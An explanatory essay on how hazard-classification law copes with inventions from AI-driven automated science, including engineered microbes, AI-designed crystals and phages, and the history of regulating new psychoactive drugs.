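# Regulating inventions from automated science that fit no existing hazard category

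## What is a hazard category, and how can an invention fall outside one?

Most safety law sorts things into hazard categories, such as flammable liquids, scheduled drugs or high-risk medical devices. A regulator, or a manufacturer following a regulator's criteria, assigns a thing to a category, and the category determines what people must do with it. This works well when new things arrive slowly and mostly resemble old ones. Automated science, meaning research in which AI systems propose, design, run or interpret experiments with little human direction, may strain this approach. Software can now propose molecules, materials and organisms in large numbers, and self-driving laboratories (robotic laboratories in which software chooses the next experiment from the results of the last) can make some of them. When an invention fits no category that a legislature or agency has written, regulators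 have to decide what to require of its maker before anyone knows whether it is harmful.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a thing's capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone comes near it. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, given the hazard and the exposure of people or ecosystems to it. Concentrated acid is equally hazardous in a sealed drum and on a factory floor, but much less risky in the drum. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), which many countries use as the template for their chemical labels, expresses this relation as hazard × exposure = risk. The formula is more a reminder than a calculation, since neither factor has a unit.

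Medicines show the difference between hazard and risk. A worker who handles a powdered drug in bulk may find a hazard label on the container, but the patient who swallows the same drug does not, because a drug agency has already judged the risk of that dose acceptable. Exposure to an invention that nobody has yet sold is largely guesswork, so assessment tends to start from the hazard.

### How a class creates a duty

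The United Nations system exists because no government could regulate every chemical one by one. Its 2023 edition has 29 hazard classes: 17 physical (explosives, flammable liquids and so on), ten for health and two for the environment. Countries pick the classes they want and write them into their own law. In the United States, the resulting workplace rule is *Hazard communication*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations. Under this rule, whoever makes or imports a chemical must classify it. A liquid classified as flammable needs a label with a pictogram and a signal word ("danger" or "warning"), a safety data sheet, and trained staff wherever people work with it. Chemical regulators use "class" for the kind of harm and "category" for its severity within the class, though elsewhere the words are interchangeable.

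Other schemes impose heavier duties. The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. Heroin is in Schedule I, for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, and making or possessing it outside approved research is a crime. The government also keeps a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins called "select agents". The eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* requires anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one to hold a certificate of registration, unless they are exempt. Medical devices fall into three classes by risk. A tongue depressor is in class I and needs no review before sale, while a pacemaker is in class III and needs full approval.

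These schemes differ in how they decide what to cover, which matters for new inventions. The select agent list is a list-based control, a rule that covers only what it names, and drug schedules began in much the same way. The chemical classes are closer to effect-based control, which covers anything with a stated effect, whatever its structure or name. A new molecule is still a flammable liquid if it catches fire within the specified temperature range. Device classes depend heavily on what the maker intends the product to do.

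### Untested and unclassifiable

A new substance can lack a classification for two reasons, which people often confuse. One is that it hasn't been tested. The United Nations system classifies substances from existing data, and its mandate does not include promoting further tests for health effects. A molecule that a robot made last week has no such data, so its maker can leave every health class blank without violating any criterion. The classes exist, and experiments would show which of them apply to the molecule.

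A thing is unclassifiable if experiments would not help to classify it, because no class has criteria for what they found. US workplace law partly addresses this with the category "hazard not otherwise classified", which covers harmful effects that are supported by scientific evidence but do not meet the criteria of any existing class. A chemical in this category still counts as hazardous. But the category requires evidence of the effect, so it does not cover a substance that nobody has studied.

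Regulators need data to deal with an untested invention, and new law to deal with one that fits no existing category. Most new molecules from automated chemistry are probably just untested, since the 29 hazard classes cover fairly well the ways a small molecule can burn, corrode or poison. Organisms and materials with living parts are harder to classify.

### Four ways of falling outside

An invention can fall outside existing hazard categories because it is missing from a list that names its close relatives, is a familiar substance in an unfamiliar form, causes a kind of harm that no class covers, or has no agency clearly responsible for it.

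A list of named hazards can miss their close relatives. When SARS-CoV-2 emerged in 2019, the select agent list already included the coronavirus that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic, but that entry did not cover the new virus. Chemists who make designer drugs exploit this weakness deliberately by changing a few atoms of a banned molecule to produce one that the drug schedules do not name. Federal agencies review the select agent list every two years and amend it through rules such as the CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins*, but they can only add hazards that someone has already noticed.

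Changing a material's physical form can affect its hazards as much as changing its chemical formula. Particles of silver or carbon a few billionths of a metre across may behave quite unlike the same material in bulk. Wood is a more familiar example, and US law already accounts for it. The workplace chemical rule, as published in the eCFR, exempts lumber if its only hazard is that it burns. The exemption doesn't cover wood that may later be sawn, because sawing makes dust, and fine dust hanging in air can flash or explode. US law therefore has a separate heading for "combustible dust", while the UN system covers dust explosions in an annex on hazards that do not result in classification.

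It is rarer for an invention to cause a kind of harm that no hazard class covers. For decades the main example in chemistry was endocrine disruption, in which a substance alters the hormone system and injures the organism or its offspring. Mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses, would be a more extreme example.

Whether any agency is responsible for an invention depends on how regulators divide the work. The best-documented case is engineered microbes meant for release outdoors. In 1986 the US government decided that existing statutes were good enough for biotechnology and that three existing agencies would share the work, an arrangement known as the Coordinated Framework. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) regulates microbes that may be plant pests, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those in food and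 medicine. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates microbial pesticides. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a catch-all chemicals law, the EPA also regulates microbes that no other agency covers, but only if they are "intergeneric", meaning that they carry DNA from another genus or DNA synthesised from scratch.

Caltech's *Policy Recommendations for the Regulation of Engineered Microbes for Environmental Release* (2024) gives the example of clothing embedded with deodorising microbes. If the microbes carry foreign genes, EPA has jurisdiction by default. If their makers only rearranged or deleted the microbes' own genes, it is unclear which agency has jurisdiction, or should have it.

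Two soil bacteria edited by the company Pivot Bio fell outside three sets of federal rules. The company edited them to keep supplying nitrogen to maize even where a farmer had spread synthetic fertiliser. USDA's biotechnology office determined that its rules did not cover the strains. EPA confirmed that they were not pesticides, because the pesticide law excludes products that help roots take up nutrients. TSCA did not apply either, because the edits added no genetic material from another genus. The company registered the microbes with individual states and began selling them in 2019, and American farmers now use them widely.

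None of this shows that the bacteria are dangerous. Caltech, whose workshop included Pivot Bio staff, argues that the origin of the DNA has little or no bearing on whether a microbe will damage an ecosystem, and that engineered microbes as a class pose only the kinds of hazard that other released microbes also pose. On that view, the trigger is badly placed, because some harmless products get a full review while a riskier one could get none.

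The same confusion can also leave a product with no workable route to market through any agency. *Modernizing Microbial Biotechnology Regulation* (2026), from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, calls these cases "regulatory dead-ends." USDA's inspection service can permit a field trial of an engineered microbe but has no procedure for commercial release. The commission adds that EPA has approved no engineered microbes for release except pesticides. That claim seems to conflict with the history in the Caltech report, in which field trials of engineered legume bacteria in the 1990s led to approval for up to 500,000 pounds a year, though the company found the product too weak to sell. The commission also wants a larger American industry and relies heavily on what developers told it, so its account of the regulatory burden probably reflects their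 view. Still, the two reports agree on the main point, that the law treats a microbe according to features with little connection to what it might do.

Europe has a related difficulty with engineered living materials, which consist wholly or partly of living cells. Examples include self-healing concrete and a skin patch that makes its own drug. *The Law and Economics of Regulation of Engineered Living Materials* (Purnhagen and Wesseler, 2026) examines seven such projects with EU funding. The materials have no strict legal definition in the EU, and their treatment usually depends on the law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). Whether that law applies depends on the technique used to alter the organism. Since a 2018 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice, lawyers have read it to cover organisms altered with recent gene-editing methods such as CRISPR, however small the change. The law exempts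 organisms mutated with chemicals or radiation, because those methods were in use before it took effect in 2001 and are presumed safe.

A bacterium with one gene deleted by CRISPR is exempt from TSCA in the United States but counts as a GMO in the European Union.

### Adding a class

Legislators and agencies can add categories, as the EU did for chemicals in 2023. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/707* created classes for endocrine disruption, one for human health and one for the environment. It also created classes for substances that persist and build up in living things, and for substances that persist and move easily through soil into water.

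The criteria for endocrine disruptors show what a new hazard class needs. Assessors classify a substance as a "known or presumed" endocrine disruptor if the evidence shows hormonal activity, an adverse effect in an intact organism or its descendants, and a biologically plausible link between the two. If this evidence is weaker, they classify the substance as "suspected." They may weigh computer predictions and data on related chemicals along with animal and human studies.

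One of the classes for mobile substances covers those that are "very persistent, very mobile". It has no toxicity test, so a chemical can enter it without evidence that it has ever hurt anything. The Commission reasoned that such substances can pass through even advanced water treatment, that exposure is difficult to reverse after release, and that nobody can predict the long-term effects. This stretches the idea of a hazard, since persistence and mobility are facts about exposure, but it shows that a legal class can be based on how hard exposure is to reverse, even when the effects are unknown.

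Less encouragingly, the regulation came long after the definition of endocrine disruptors it builds on, which the World Health Organization published in 2002. The EU wrote criteria for biocides in 2017 and for plant protection products in 2018. Under the general chemicals law, the duty to classify began in May 2025 for new substances and in November 2026 for substances already on the market. Mixtures already on sale have until May 2028, according to *Addition of New Hazard Classes to the CLP Regulation*, from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a new kind of thing and the first rule that fits it. The chemicals appeared well before 2002, but even counting from that year, the lag was 15 years for the first of these criteria and 23 for the first duty under the general law.

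Adding substances to a hazard class also takes time. The Commission missed its 11 June 2026 deadline to transfer over a hundred substances that regulators had already identified under other EU laws, according to *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances* by the law firm Keller and Heckman.

Endocrine disruption is still only a candidate for a hazard class at the UN. HEJSupport (2026), an advocacy group that attended a working meeting in May, reported that the EU and the United States were running pilot studies on whether the existing classes already capture the harm well enough. This is reasonable to check, because many endocrine disruptors damage reproduction or cause cancer, which both have classes, and a new class is useful only if the old ones miss something. The UN does revise its list. For example, the United Nations (2025) widened its ozone-layer class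 in the next edition to include substances that contribute to global warming.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Committee procedure accounts for some of this delay. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described another cause in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. He added that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

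In one of Caltech's case histories, developers engineered a bacterium to break down Agent Orange, the toxic defoliant that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. EPA wanted assurance that the genes could not pass to disease-causing bacteria, which might then feed on the defoliant. The developers could not show this, and nobody ever used the microbe. It is unclear how far regulators weighed that remote possibility against the harm of leaving the poison in the ground.

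In the other, after a 1989 fire in an oil shale mine polluted the surrounding water, scientists in Estonia released a bacterium that degrades phenol. It worked, but six years later researchers found the introduced genes in other bacteria in the local river system. By then there was no practical way to remove the genes, and it is still unknown whether their spread did any harm.

To keep technology controllable, Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, preferring technologies whose errors are easy to correct, and preventing any one technology from becoming so entrenched that society cannot do without it. Genus and Stirling add that knowing about a whole class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the biggest mistakes, even when little is known about the technology at hand. By these standards, released microbes look worse than most new molecules because they reproduce,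 spread by wind and water, and exchange genes with nearby organisms, although engineers can remove some of these abilities before release.

### One material, nine schemes

Suppose a self-driving laboratory designs a cladding panel for outside walls. The panel is made of ordinary minerals and a well-known polymer, and it contains spores of a harmless soil bacterium. When the panel cracks and rain gets in, the spores germinate and the bacteria deposit new mineral until the crack closes. To make this reliable, the laboratory's software deleted two of the bacterium's genes with CRISPR and moved a third. The panel is hypothetical but plausible. NextSkins' *What if your everyday care products were alive, therapeutic and regenerative?* describes a self-regenerating material, under development with EU funding, made of mineral-bearing biopolymers that host bacterial spores.

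| Scheme | What brings a thing under it | What happens to the panel |
|---|---|---|
| UN chemical classes | Data that match the criteria of a class | The mineral and polymer match none, and no class covers reproduction or gene transfer |
| US workplace chemical rule | A hazardous chemical that workers may meet | The finished panel is probably an exempt "article", and the rule excludes biological hazards |
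| US drug schedules | A controlled drug | Outside |
| US select agent list | A listed pathogen or toxin | Outside |
| US medical device classes | A medical purpose | Outside: it is a building product |
| USDA plant pest rules | A plant pest, or DNA from one | Outside |
| EPA pesticide law | A purpose of controlling pests | Outside |
| EPA review of microbes under TSCA | DNA from another genus, or fully synthetic DNA | Outside: the bacterium has only its own genes |
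| EU GMO law | A modification technique without a long safety record | Inside, because of CRISPR |

Small changes to the panel would alter the American result. If the bacteria carried a gene from another genus, the maker would have to notify EPA before manufacture and get approval before an outdoor trial. Claiming that the panel kills mould would probably make it a pesticide, and the FDA would regulate a version for dressing wounds. The maker's claims don't affect how long the spores last in the soil under the wall. In Europe, the panel would no longer be covered by GMO law if the laboratory had produced the same deletions by irradiating bacteria and selecting the useful mutants. As designed, the panel could go on sale in the United States without any federal agency having asked for tests of the spores. Product liability would still apply, but only after someone could show an injury and trace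 it to the wall.

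## How much that is new does automated science really produce?

The self-healing wall panel is hypothetical. How often regulators will face a real invention like it depends on how many of the inventions AI systems propose are ever made. An invention goes through five stages before it reaches the public: someone predicts it, makes it, tests it, scales up production and sells it. Headline writers tend to quote the number of predictions because it is the largest of the five.

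In the best-known cases, researchers tested whether their inventions worked, for example whether a virus could infect its host. Testing whether an invention harms people or ecosystems requires different methods, and almost none of the published results concern it.

### Crystals

The largest count comes from GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), a machine-learning system built by Google DeepMind. Its developers trained it on data from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. GNoME proposed new crystals and discarded the unpromising ones. The developers checked the rest with slower quantum-mechanical calculations, then retrained the system on the results. According to Berkeley Lab, this produced 2.2 million crystal structures, and the researchers predicted that 380,000 of them were stable.

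Stability here is calculated, and the calculation does not provide a method for making the crystal. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known compounds containing the same elements would have lower energy, since otherwise it would tend to break down into them. The result depends on which compounds are included in the comparison. In a conference talk, Aykol (2024), a Google DeepMind researcher, described the 2.2 million crystals as stable "with respect to" the Materials Project. When the developers also compared the new crystals with one another, about 380,000 remained stable.

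Google DeepMind (2023) reported that laboratories around the world, working independently of GNoME, had made 736 of the structures that GNoME predicted to be stable, or about 0.2% of them. These results are good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but they are a poor measure of how many new substances GNoME has led to, because the 736 materials would exist without it.

The A-Lab at Berkeley is a self-driving laboratory that tries to make such crystals. Robots mix and heat powders, and software interprets the X-ray pattern of the product. If the target has not formed, the software chooses another recipe. In 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. They had chosen the targets using Materials Project data and some of GNoME's computations, and they called the materials novel in the paper's title.

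In 2024 a group of solid-state chemists that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton and Robert Palgrave of University College London disputed this, concluding that none of the products was new. They considered the software's reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable and also found a problem in the predictions. The calculations give each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials two metals often share positions at random. A compound predicted to be new can therefore turn out to be a disordered version that chemists described years ago. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, accepted that a human could analyse the measurements better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* reportedly corrected the paper in January 2026, changing the title and reducing the count to 36 of 57.

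That would lower the success rate from 71% to 63%, which is still respectable for a robot working from computed targets. The argument about novelty matters more for safety than the count does, because chemists may already have hazard data for an oxide they have handled for decades but have none for an unprecedented compound.

### Designed viruses

Biologists have gone beyond prediction and made things that reproduce. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages (phages), which are viruses that infect bacteria. They first released the work in September 2025 as *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. The version in *Science* dropped "novel" from the title but still describes the phages as different from any known in nature.

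Their models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, learned from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting the next letter. The team took as its template a phage called ΦX174, which has 11 genes and only about 5,400 letters of DNA. Biologists have studied it for decades, and the strain of *E. coli* it infects does not cause disease. The design process had several steps:

1. The team trained the models further on about 15,000 genomes from the same family of viruses.
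2. It gave them the first few letters that ΦX174 and its close relatives share, and the models wrote the rest.
3. It filtered thousands of results for length, gene arrangement, difference from known phages, and the protein that determines which bacteria a phage can enter.
4. It synthesised nearly 300 of the surviving genomes and put them into bacteria.

Sixteen of them, a little over 5%, produced working phages.

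The working phages infected only their intended host. Some grew about as well as natural relatives, and one used a DNA-packaging protein from a distantly related phage. A mixture of the designed phages quickly overcame the resistance that two strains of *E. coli* had developed to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not.

This is promising for medicine, since doctors would like to use phages against bacteria that antibiotics no longer kill. It also shows that a designed virus can do something its closest natural relatives cannot. That matters for assessment because biologists usually judge an unfamiliar microbe partly by its relatives. *From prompts to genomes*, an article on AI-driven sequence design, argues more generally that the less a design resembles known sequences, the less reliable evidence from similarity becomes, and the more important it is to test function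 and safety.

Phage design has not advanced much beyond the third stage. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society that indexes scientific literature, counted 88 documents on designing genetic sequences with AI. Only eight were patents, and only eight dealt with whole genomes or chromosomes.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The phage team ran its own experiments, but robots did most of the bench work in a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments, Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells.

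In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report testing 29,527 different mixtures over six rounds and 36,000 over the whole six-month project. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives 36,000 for the six rounds alone.) The best mixture made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier work.

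It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the earlier record, but Ginkgo's staff had also just improved the cell extract and the DNA template. The gain also may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tested one of the mixtures on twelve others, only six appeared on a standard gel, although a more sensitive test detected nine.

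The mixtures combined salts, sugars, amino acids, buffers and other ingredients, mostly familiar from earlier recipes, in new proportions. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional reagents, but in practice the suppliers' catalogues limited what the system could invent. The staff bought the reagents they could find on sale and left out most of the enzymes it suggested because no supplier stocked them.

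Before the robots ran anything, software checked that each design was valid and that the equipment could carry it out. Only two of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental flaws, and in one of those every well contained only glucose and ribose. The constraints Smith and colleagues describe cover matters such as volumes, controls and plate layout, rather than hazard. That seems reasonable with ingredients this mild, but the same check would be much less reassuring in a laboratory with more reactive chemicals.

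This may be the only one of these projects to have reached the fifth stage. Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news, reports that the work led to a product on sale, but this is weak evidence. If the report is correct, the most commercially advanced of these results is also one of the least novel.

### A CRISPR-like system

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Anthropic had asked its Claude model to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours, in 949 sessions, without human input. They scored 3,564 families of possible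 partner proteins and filed 19 reports for scientists to review.

One report described an enzyme gene in phage DNA, next to a partner gene and a row of evenly spaced repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on those RNAs. The few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA, so this one might too. Its function was still unknown in early October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

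The novelty of Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery is disputed. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reported that a University of Copenhagen biologist said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. Bot Mutiny reports that the team had been studying the enzymes for four years. The biologist did not allege deliberate copying, according to Hunt's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

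This is a discovery rather than an invention, whoever deserves the credit. The enzyme system already existed in phages, so finding it created no new hazard. The discovery could still lead to inventions. Researchers first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first CRISPR-based medicine in 2023. Automated science may shorten that interval, but clinical trials and manufacturing would still take years.

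### Proteins and catalysts

AI systems also design individual molecules. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed protein binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the designs worked for 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of the designs bound, compared with 10% to 15% for the field. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, which is good evidence that they do bind. But a protein that binds its target may also bind something else in the body or provoke an immune reaction, and a binding test would not necessarily reveal either.

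The chemistry in Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* is more modest. Claude took about 20 minutes to interpret a contract laboratory's raw measurements of a compound's identity and purity, and its answers matched the laboratory's own. This saves chemists time but produces no new substance. CRESt, a robotic platform that searches for catalysts containing several metals, is more like the A-Lab. *Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI* (2025) explains that the platform combines several kinds of data because a catalyst's performance depends on its processing and fine structure as well as its composition. A safety assessor would need to know about the same features, since two catalysts with the same formula can differ in how much dust they shed or how readily their metals dissolve.

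None of these inventions is a device. Device classes depend heavily on intended use, so the law would still treat a heart valve designed by software as a heart valve, though assessors might need different tests if its shape or material were unusual.

### New to a database, new to a regulator

Far less of what automated science produces is new to regulators than to databases. A crystal is new to a database if it matches no entry, but it is new to a regulator only if existing categories and evidence leave open what its maker must do.

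| Output | Furthest stage | New to a database? | New to a regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME's crystals | Predicted, with 736 made independently | Yes | Mostly no, since their elements are familiar |
| A-Lab's powders | Made | Disputed | Probably not |
| Designed phages | Tested for function | Yes | Partly, since their relatives are a weaker guide |
| GPT-5's mixtures | Sold, according to one weak source | Yes, as recipes | No |
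| CRISPR-like system | Found in nature, partly tested | Disputed | Not until someone makes a tool from it |
| Protein binders | Tested for function | Yes | Untested, but drug law would cover them as medicines |

The judgements in the last column are open to argument. An inorganic crystal's toxicity depends largely on its elements and how easily they dissolve, and European law already classifies most lead and cadmium compounds as groups. So an assessor could say something useful about many of GNoME's crystals before anyone had made them, but less about how they would behave as very fine particles. For a mixture of known chemicals, the rules often let the maker work out the health hazards from those of the ingredients.

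The phages are the hardest case. American law would cover them as medicines or pesticides, depending on their use, but assessors are short of evidence because no natural relative is close enough to stand in for the design. The binders also fit existing categories, and assessors are short of evidence on them too. None of these cases shows automated science producing something that could not be classified after testing.

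That may be reassuring, but the sample is small and the developers chose what to publish. Companies have little reason to announce failed designs, and a confidential design could be stranger than anything in the table. An agency's workload depends mostly on how many substances reach manufacture, and the prediction of 2.2 million crystals is very weak evidence of that number.

### Where hazard begins

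A crystal that exists only as coordinates in a database becomes a hazard only when somebody makes it, even if nobody has yet measured how severe the hazard is. At that point a laboratory usually has a few grams or less, handled by trained staff, which is one reason chemicals laws tend to have exemptions for research. Exposure grows when a factory starts making tonnes. For most chemicals, scale-up is therefore a useful time to check, because the substance exists and assessors can test it before the public is exposed to it.

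Organisms multiply without a factory, so the useful precautions are the ones taken before an organism is made. King and colleagues chose a harmless host and a well-studied template before they synthesised anything. Anthropic says its laboratory works only at the two lowest of the four biosafety levels and handles no pathogens that can infect humans. Bot Mutiny notes that the company's announcement mentions no outside oversight of the laboratory.

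For organisms, even a predicted design can matter, because commercial suppliers make DNA to order and a genome sequence is therefore close to a recipe. This is the main argument for screening designs before anyone builds them. A sequence on a computer is not a hazard in itself, but someone with the right skills and equipment may need little further work to make a virus from it.

Very potent drugs also leave little time between synthesis and harm. A gram of fentanyl contains thousands of doses, so a small illicit laboratory can make a new analogue and start selling it without scaling up production.

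## What happened when new drugs were designed faster than they could be banned?

The makers of fentanyl analogues are part of a trade that has tested drug law for about two decades. Drug agencies call its products new psychoactive substances, meaning mind-altering drugs that the United Nations drug treaties did not cover when they came on sale. Many were invented earlier and are new only to the street market. For example, the chemist Paul Janssen developed the orphines, a family of opioids that now worries several agencies, as candidate painkillers in the 1960s, according to the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises British ministers (ACMD, 2026).

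By August 2026 the UN drugs office had received reports of 1,525 of these drugs, 110 of them for the first time in its 2025/6 reporting period (UNODC, 2026). Fewer are on sale in any one year. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counted 755 on the global market in 2024, including 118 that nobody had identified before. The European Union's drugs agency monitors 1,050 and received first reports of 50 in 2025, about one a week (EUDA, 2026).

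Legislators have tried banning drugs by name, banning anything similar to a named drug, banning whole chemical families (generic control) and banning anything with a psychoactive effect. New Zealand also offered to license products that proved safe enough. Since 2024, an orphine opioid called cychlorphine has appeared in jurisdictions that take different approaches, which makes it useful for comparing them.

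### From seizure to risk assessment

On 14 August 2024 Swedish police seized 0.96 grams of a whitish powder, and chemical analysis identified it as cychlorphine. The case then passed through the EU's early warning system, in which a national office in each country collects findings and sends them to the EUDA. The initial report on the drug by EUDA (2026) gives the steps:

1. In February 2025 the agency formally notified member states of the new substance.
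2. In March 2025 it began intensive monitoring, which obliges countries to speed up their reports of anything involving the drug.
3. In April 2026 it checked the evidence against five criteria: health problems, social problems, seizures, pharmacology (including comparison with better-studied drugs) and potential to spread. Cychlorphine met all but the one on social problems.
4. It then collected more data from every member state. It also asked the European Medicines Agency whether any medicine contained the drug, and the police agency Europol whether criminal groups were involved.
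5. In June 2026 it published the initial report, which the European Commission uses to decide whether to request a full risk assessment.

The EU can ban a drug only after that assessment, and the ban takes time too. EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* describes the last stages for three synthetic stimulants. The agency assessed their risks in May 2025, EU control took effect in January 2026, and national governments had until July 2026 to change their laws.

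By the spring of 2026, four countries had confirmed cychlorphine in 31 deaths. It had caused or contributed to at least 17 of them, though most of the dead had taken other drugs as well. The true numbers are probably higher, because some laboratories don't routinely test for it. Samples from Austria and France later suggested that the drug had reached Europe by June 2024, two months before the Swedish seizure. Monitoring also has gaps in the United States, where GAO, Congress's auditor, found that reporting requirements vary between states and localities, and that police do not always tell hospitals and medical examiners about emerging drugs.

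### Naming drugs one at a time

A list of banned molecules gives everyone fair warning. A chemist can look up whether a molecule is on it, and a prosecutor has to prove only that the defendant had that molecule and knew enough about it. But a supplier can also use the list to find a molecule that isn't banned.

The EU controlled the stimulant 4-MMC, better known as mephedrone, in 2010. It then controlled 3-MMC in 2022 and 2-MMC, along with two other stimulants, in 2026. The number in each name shows where one small group of atoms sits on the molecule. The bans had little visible effect on the trade in synthetic cathinones, the family of stimulants that includes these drugs. According to the EUDA, reported imports and seizures of synthetic cathinones rose from 4.5 tonnes in 2021 to 27 tonnes in 2022 and 37 tonnes in 2023, although a few bulk shipments from India made up most of this.

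Sedatives show the same pattern. British advisers recommended control of 15 more benzodiazepines in 2024, and by April 2026 they were writing to the minister about another (ACMD, 2026) while further compounds kept appearing. International control is even slower. In March 2026 the UN's drugs commission added three substances to the treaties (UNODC, 2026), compared with 110 new arrivals. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average new drug lasts less than two years in a national market, and many disappear before a treaty body would have finished reviewing them.

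Temporary bans are meant to close the gap between a new drug's appearance and its ban. In Britain a minister can make a temporary class drug order, which lasts up to a year while the government's advisers, the ACMD, gather evidence. The ACMD called for action on the orphines on 30 April 2026, and an order on seven of them came into force on 11 June. According to the UK government's *Circular 002/2026* (2026), three of the seven had already featured in British deaths, and the other four were included because the EU's agency had found them on European markets. This early warning let ministers act on those four before anyone in Britain was known to have died from them, but the order came more than a year after deaths involving the other three began.

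A temporary order can also remove an existing offence. Britain's general ban on psychoactive substances makes it an offence to possess one in prison. Once a temporary order names a drug, the general ban no longer applies to it, and the order contains no possession offence. For this reason, a minister rejected temporary orders for an opioid and several sedatives in 2016, and permanent control followed about six months later.

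### "Substantially similar"

The United States passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act in 1986 to control new drugs before they were individually listed. Under the Act, courts treat an unlisted drug as if it were in Schedule I, the strictest schedule, if its maker or seller intends people to consume it and it is an analogue of a drug in Schedule I or II. An analogue has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug. It also has a substantially similar or greater effect on the nervous system, or the seller claims or intends that it does. The Act's wording leaves room to argue about whether prosecutors must prove both structure and effect, but the government has accepted in court that they must.

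The Act contains no measure of similarity. Expert witnesses can disagree about whether two molecules are similar, and a jury then decides. Its verdict does not add the drug to any schedule, so the next prosecutor has to prove the similarity again.

In *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court considered what a seller must know to be convicted. Stephen McFadden supplied "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine, to a Virginia video store for $15 a gram, and the store's owner resold them for $30 to $70. Some of his labels used language from the Act to state that the contents were not for human consumption or included no analogues of certain listed drugs. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether McFadden meant people to consume the powders, but not whether he knew they were controlled, and the jury convicted him.

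The Court held that this was not enough. Prosecutors must show that a seller knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. They can do so by proving either that he knew the drug was controlled, even if he could not have named it, or that he knew which analogue it was, even if he had never heard of the Act. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted the second method. He wrote that a person can learn little about an obscure drug's legal status from its name, and gave the example of two common cough suppressants, only one of which is a controlled drug.

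McFadden's labels suggest he understood the Act quite well, and the Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered. Prosecutors would find it harder to prove knowledge against a seller who is more careful about what he writes down. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports the Justice Department's view that analogue cases are burdensome because of the chemistry involved. A test of resemblance is also least useful for the most unfamiliar substances. The report adds that some synthetic drugs may not qualify as analogues at all, because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of more than one class of drug.

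The Act's effect on supply is difficult to isolate. One piece of evidence is that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) asked for something stronger even though it could already use the analogue law against the new fentanyls.

### Banning a chemical family

Generic control replaces the jury's judgement with a chemical definition. The law describes a core structure and a set of changes to it, and bans every molecule that fits, including those nobody has made. Germany's New Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 first covered two families, one of stimulants and one of drugs that imitate cannabis, and the government has since added others. China put all fentanyl-like substances under control in 2019 and the nitazenes, another family of potent opioids, in July 2025.

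The DEA put a class of "fentanyl-related substances" into Schedule I by a temporary order in February 2018. Congress extended the order several times and made it permanent in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). The class covers substances that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change. The government may publish a list of drugs that fit this definition, but a drug that fits is controlled even if it is not listed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the class includes thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. This seems to be why the DEA could not make the class permanent through its own procedures, which require findings about a drug's effects.

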